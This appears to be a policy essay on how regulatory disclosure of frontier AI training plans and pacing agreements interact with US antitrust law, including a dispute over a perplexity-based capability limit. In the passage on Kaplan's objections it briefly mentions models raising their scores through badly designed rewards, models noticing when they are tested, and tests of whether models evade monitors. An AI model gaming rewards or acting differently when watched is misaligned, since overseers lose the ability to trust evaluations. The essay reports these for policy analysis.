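Suppose developers A and B sell similar coding models. If A learns that B cut its price last month, B's customers are already paying less and A has to respond. But if A learns in January that B won't release a better model before September, A can delay its own price cut until August. B might even reveal its schedule on purpose to see whether A will slow down too, and change the plan if A doesn't.

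Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), the Supreme Court decided that companies can break it without agreeing on a price. Eighteen makers of cardboard boxes, with about 90% of shipments from plants in the southeastern United States, told each other on request what they had last charged or quoted a particular customer. Each expected the same in return, but none agreed to charge a particular price. The Court ruled against them because the exchange had kept prices from falling as far as they otherwise would have. A few sellers dominated the market, their boxes were much alike, and customers bought about as many boxes whatever the price, so a seller who knew a rival's price tended to match it.

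In 1978 the US Supreme Court said that exchanging prices is not automatically illegal, and that judges should look at the structure of the industry and the kind of information exchanged. A federal appeals court applied that test in *Todd v. Exxon* (2001). Todd, an Exxon employee, alleged that 14 oil and petrochemical companies swapped detailed surveys of what they paid managers and technical staff, including their budgets for future pay, and met to discuss them. She did not have to show that they had agreed on salaries. The court treated old data as the least worrying and future plans as the most worrying. It also held against the companies the fact that employees could not see the surveys and use them to bargain. The ruling let her case continue but did not decide whether the companies had broken the law.

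Frontier AI has few sellers, as both of those industries did. But its products differ more than cardboard boxes do and change within months, which makes it harder for companies to settle into matching each other. Although training dates aren't prices, companies compete to have the better model first, so a judge could treat an exchange of release schedules much like an exchange of pay budgets.

When the law requires a company to file its plan with a regulator, the risk to competition arises if the plan then reaches the company's rivals. The filing itself is not an agreement with them.

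### How a regulator can pass plans between rivals

Disclosure can most easily harm competition when an agency publishes too much. If the agency posted every notice of a training run on its website, with the start date, size and expected release date, each developer would learn things its lawyers would never let it ask a competitor.

Officials can also give away one company's plans while talking to another. An official might ask a company why it allows outside testers one week when "others" allow four, and with so few developers, the company could probably guess whom the official meant. If the government's testers tell a company that they have no room in September, it can infer that a rival has a model almost ready.

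The third way is to ask every company to adopt one company's practice. Wills wants supervisors to spread good safety practices, which would be welcome for something like a better way of detecting stolen model weights. But suppose company A waits 60 days between finishing a model and releasing it. If officials persuade every company to do the same, they set a common pace for the industry, and this burdens A the least because it already works that way.

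Companies that comply with a regulator's informal request may still be liable under competition law. In a 1940 case about oil companies that bought up surplus petrol, the US Supreme Court held that officials' knowledge or tacit approval gave the companies no immunity. A binding legal duty is much safer for companies, which is another reason for regulators to put requests to change a plan in writing and base them on a statute.

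### Aggregation, delay and separate files

Until 2023, American competition agencies told health-care providers that they could normally share surveys of prices and wages if a third party ran the survey, the data were more than three months old, at least five providers contributed, and no provider accounted for more than a quarter of any figure. The agencies withdrew this guidance as outdated, but it is still a useful test of whether combined figures would reveal an individual company's data.

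Publishing a total for frontier developers could often reveal an individual company's plans. Suppose five of them plan to use 10, 4, 3, 2 and 1 units of computing power next year, and the regulator publishes the total of 20. If the company with 4 units estimates that the three smallest plan about 6 between them, it can work out that the largest company plans about 10. A range would reveal less, and "between three and six very large runs in the next six months" would be enough for an electricity company or a school system. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies publish normalised figures for computing power, such as growth since last year, instead of absolute amounts.

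Delaying disclosure works well for dates and sizes, which matter less to rivals once the model is out, but less well for training methods, which rivals may still want to copy a year later.

The agency could assign each developer its own team, with files that the other teams cannot open. Someone still has to compare the companies, or officials will miss faults the companies share. A small central group could read everything but send out only questions and warnings, and record each message that goes to more than one company. After an incident like OpenAI's, the group's warning need not mention what OpenAI was training at the time.

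### Would publishing plans speed up a race?

Developers face what Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls a prisoner's dilemma. Each might prefer that they all slow down, but each gains by carrying on whatever the others do. Publishing plans could make this worse if rivals learn that a competitor is ahead and both can and do speed up in response. Charnock and colleagues warn that if a company publicly revealed a big shift of computing power towards internal use, competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own AI-assisted research.

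Developers often already know when a rival is ahead. They can test a rival's model the day it is released, they hire each other's staff, and they read each other's securities filings. They learn something new from a published plan mainly when the lead is in unreleased models or a training run that has not started, which is also when officials most need to know about it.

How rivals can respond to a disclosure depends on what they learn from it. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow so closely. They benefit from released models, proven techniques, leaks and theft. A training run's start date gives rivals nothing to copy, and one that hears in January about a huge run in April can't build a data centre by then. It can, however,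 cut the safety tests on a model it has nearly finished, which is among the quickest and most dangerous ways to respond.

Published results can also show rivals where to invest. OpenAI disclosed how accurately its model predicted text at the point when the model began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. A competitor whose models predict text less accurately now has a stronger reason to invest in pretraining.

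The claim that rivals would respond to disclosure by hurrying is the weakest part of the argument. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled teams that can skimp on safety to finish first, and found that the danger grows as teams learn more about each other's abilities. Their model assumes that the first team to succeed gets something enormously powerful, so losing by even a week is a severe loss. A company that expected to share the market would have less reason to hurry.

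Secrecy can also make companies hurry, because they may assume the worst about their rivals. Suppose a developer needs eight weeks to test a model properly, but would cut this to four if it thought a rival was likely enough to launch within a month. It puts the chance of that at 50%. A calm developer, which cuts its tests only if the chance is above 60%, takes the full eight weeks. If rivals had to publish their launch dates, it would learn half the time that a launch was close, and its average would fall to six weeks. A nervous developer, which cuts its tests if the chance is above 40%, takes four weeks without the dates, and publication would raise its average to six.

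The effect of disclosure on competition depends on how nervous developers are, and there is some evidence that they are nervous. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman write that the company increasingly makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories apply comparable standards, and that its pause in September 2026 came at "a real competitive cost". But accurate information doesn't always calm people. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian notes that evaluations over the past year consistently put Chinese models behind American ones, yet many people in the United States kept describing China as catching up or even winning, and worried about what the benchmarks might have missed. Her example concerns rival countries, whose claims are harder to check than those of companies under one regulator.

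What companies disclose probably matters more than how much they disclose. A company that announces eight weeks of testing gives its rivals time to test properly too, while one that announces a single week pressures them to hurry. A legal minimum testing period would stop companies from announcing such short ones. Exact launch dates are more likely to cause a rush, and officials can use them without publishing them.

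### OpenAI's measure and Anthropic's objections

In late 2026 the leading developers began to discuss pacing, which means deliberately slowing progress so that safety work can keep up. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that they agree not to exceed shared limits on their models' abilities until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour better. He wanted to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token.

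A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its log-perplexity, or loss, is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. With natural logarithms, the usual convention, GPT-3.5's score of about 0.99 means that it typically gave the right token a probability of 37%. OpenAI's mathematical breakthroughs began at a score of about 0.76, which corresponds to 47%. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, which is about 50%.

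PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no initial limit and no date. It also reports that Microsoft's AI chief thinks different companies' scores are not directly comparable, which Pachocki accepts is a problem. OpenAI measured its scores on its own internal code, so rivals cannot repeat the test. If everyone used a public text instead, companies could train on it. A neutral tester could keep a hidden text and run every company's models on it, including unreleased ones.

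On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer published his company's own loss figures in reply. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it as a limit. The main difficulty is that loss ignores whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning after pretraining. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for OpenAI's models:

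| Model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Kaplan also warns that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, where a badly designed reward can teach a model to raise its score in unintended ways. Among Anthropic's recent models, the larger ones did better on automated tests for misaligned behaviour, though he cautions that models are getting better at noticing when they are being tested.

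Companies could also cheat on a perplexity limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover observe in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026) that a developer could surely build a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Suppose that one token in a hundred contains a Z, and that the model gives each of those a probability of one in a million. A model that would otherwise score 0.70 would then score about 0.83 and look about a generation older. Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be good, though weaker than other pacing proposals.

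Kaplan's objections would defeat a limit based on perplexity alone, but Pachocki suggested "perplexity and other measurements". The two differ mostly over which other measurements matter. Kaplan would rather combine capability tests after training, direct tests of whether models can evade monitors, tracking of how much AI speeds up research, embedded outside evaluators, and a delay before a company uses a new model to build the next. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, would likewise give AI's share of development work and progress in monitoring at least as much attention as performance measures.

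### What a shared limit would require companies to reveal

Developers would keep to a common limit only if they believed their rivals were doing so too. They would need less information to believe this than it might seem, provided a neutral party holds the details.

| What each company wants to know about its rivals | The least it needs to hear | Who could hold the details |
|---|---|---|
| Have they reached the limit? | Yes or no | A tester with a hidden text |
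| Will their next run cross it? | Whether the forecast is above or below the limit | A regulator with the run's size and date |
| Do their safeguards meet the agreed standard? | Pass or fail | Embedded evaluators |

If only one company had reached the limit, the others would learn from even these short answers that it was ahead, but they would not learn its methods, budget or release date.

American law already allows a good deal of cooperation on safety, and each company may slow down on its own, as Anthropic did when it delayed pretraining. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* compares sharing vulnerabilities, incident reports and defensive techniques to exchanging cybersecurity warnings, but places discussions of release dates, training investment or the pace of progress much closer to restraining competition. A joint promise to slow down could count as an agreement to restrict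 output, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. A statute that gives joint research ventures gentler treatment in court only partly protects these agreements.

Companies that limit competition for safety reasons may still violate antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings, because the Sherman Act does not let companies argue that competition itself is harmful. One expert on the panel for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cited this case to argue that officials should not weigh lost competition against safety. Most of the panel opposed an antitrust exemption for AI companies but would welcome guidance from the antitrust agencies.

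Amodei asked in September for a narrow government waiver covering certain safety conversations. OpenAI's chief lobbyist said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. OpenAI is probably right that conversations about faults and attacks don't need one. Amodei's caution makes more sense for an agreement on the pace of development. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, thinks competition law might prevent a coordinated pause.

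On 18 September four paying subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, claiming that an illegal pact to slow development would make their subscriptions less valuable. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026), their evidence is largely that the other companies' leaders publicly agreed with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's essay on the day he published it. This evidence seems weak, since the leaders could agree with the essay without agreeing on a plan. A signed agreement to limit development, with a system for checking compliance, would give plaintiffs much stronger evidence.

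Official guidance is thin as well. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and asked for comments on new ones in February 2026, but had issued no replacement by the summer, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The Justice Department has resumed writing business review letters, in which it tells a company whether it would challenge a proposed arrangement (Phelan, Folio and Worth, 2026, *What To Know As DOJ Antitrust Biz Review Letters Return*). In September the head of its antitrust division said no frontier laboratory had asked to meet him, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. He was also considering whether to update the agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity, which reassured companies that they could share technical warnings.

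Such guidance and letters do not bind private plaintiffs or the states. In their comments on the new guidelines, the attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia opposed industry-specific exceptions and singled out information sharing as a concern, according to Mondaq's *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities For Competitor Collaborations*.

An antitrust exemption passed by Congress gives stronger protection. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 exempts companies that exchange warnings about cyber threats and ways to defend against them, but it expressly does not permit them to exchange information about future competitive planning. Developers could therefore use it to share details of a newly discovered attack on model weights, but not a training schedule. Congress passed the Act for ten years, let it lapse for some weeks in autumn 2025, and then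 revived it through short extensions, one of which ran only to the end of September 2026. A company that wants to rely on it after that date has to check whether Congress has renewed it again.

### Who gains from disclosure rules

Reporting costs take a larger share of revenue at small companies, because much of the work is the same whatever a company's size. Suppose writing safety documents and answering officials costs $2 million a year. That is 0.01% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion and 2% for one that earns $100 million. Exempting companies below $500 million in revenue, as SB 53 does for its main duties, would keep the cost to at most 0.4% of revenue for covered companies. A post on X, reproduced by The Code, defends Anthropic's policy proposals and cites that exemption as evidence that Anthropic tries to burden leading developers while helping smaller ones.

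Exemptions based on revenue can also miss important developers, since a start-up with rich investors could train a powerful model before it earned anything. Thresholds based on computing power have a similar weakness. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and many took far fewer, according to figures from Kaplan reported by IT之家. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal used that threshold, so it would not have required notice of those runs, although Anthropic is among the leading developers.

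Small companies have better grounds for complaint about access. The White House previewed its unpublished framework for testing AI models to a selected group of companies that included few smaller or open-source developers. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that more than 25 organisations from the left and the right have asked the White House to publish the text. A company that has read the framework can prepare for the tests and plan its launch around them. The disadvantage is smaller for open-source developers, because the framework reportedly leaves out open models, and greater for a small company with a fast-improving closed model, which could fall under rules it has never seen.

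Large companies would gain most from helping to decide when a model may proceed. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said that companies seeking both regulation and an antitrust exemption were asking for "barriers to entry". Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller developer Cohere, objected to letting a few commercially aligned companies write the rules under a waiver. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption a ruse.

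A perplexity limit would at first help smaller developers, contrary to what these critics fear. If the limit were 0.70 and a smaller company's best model scored 0.85, the rule would hold back only the leaders while the smaller company caught up. Once the smaller company reached the limit, though, it would have to meet a monitoring standard that the leaders had designed around their own tools. Smaller developers therefore have more to lose from being excluded from the talks on that standard than from having to report their plans.
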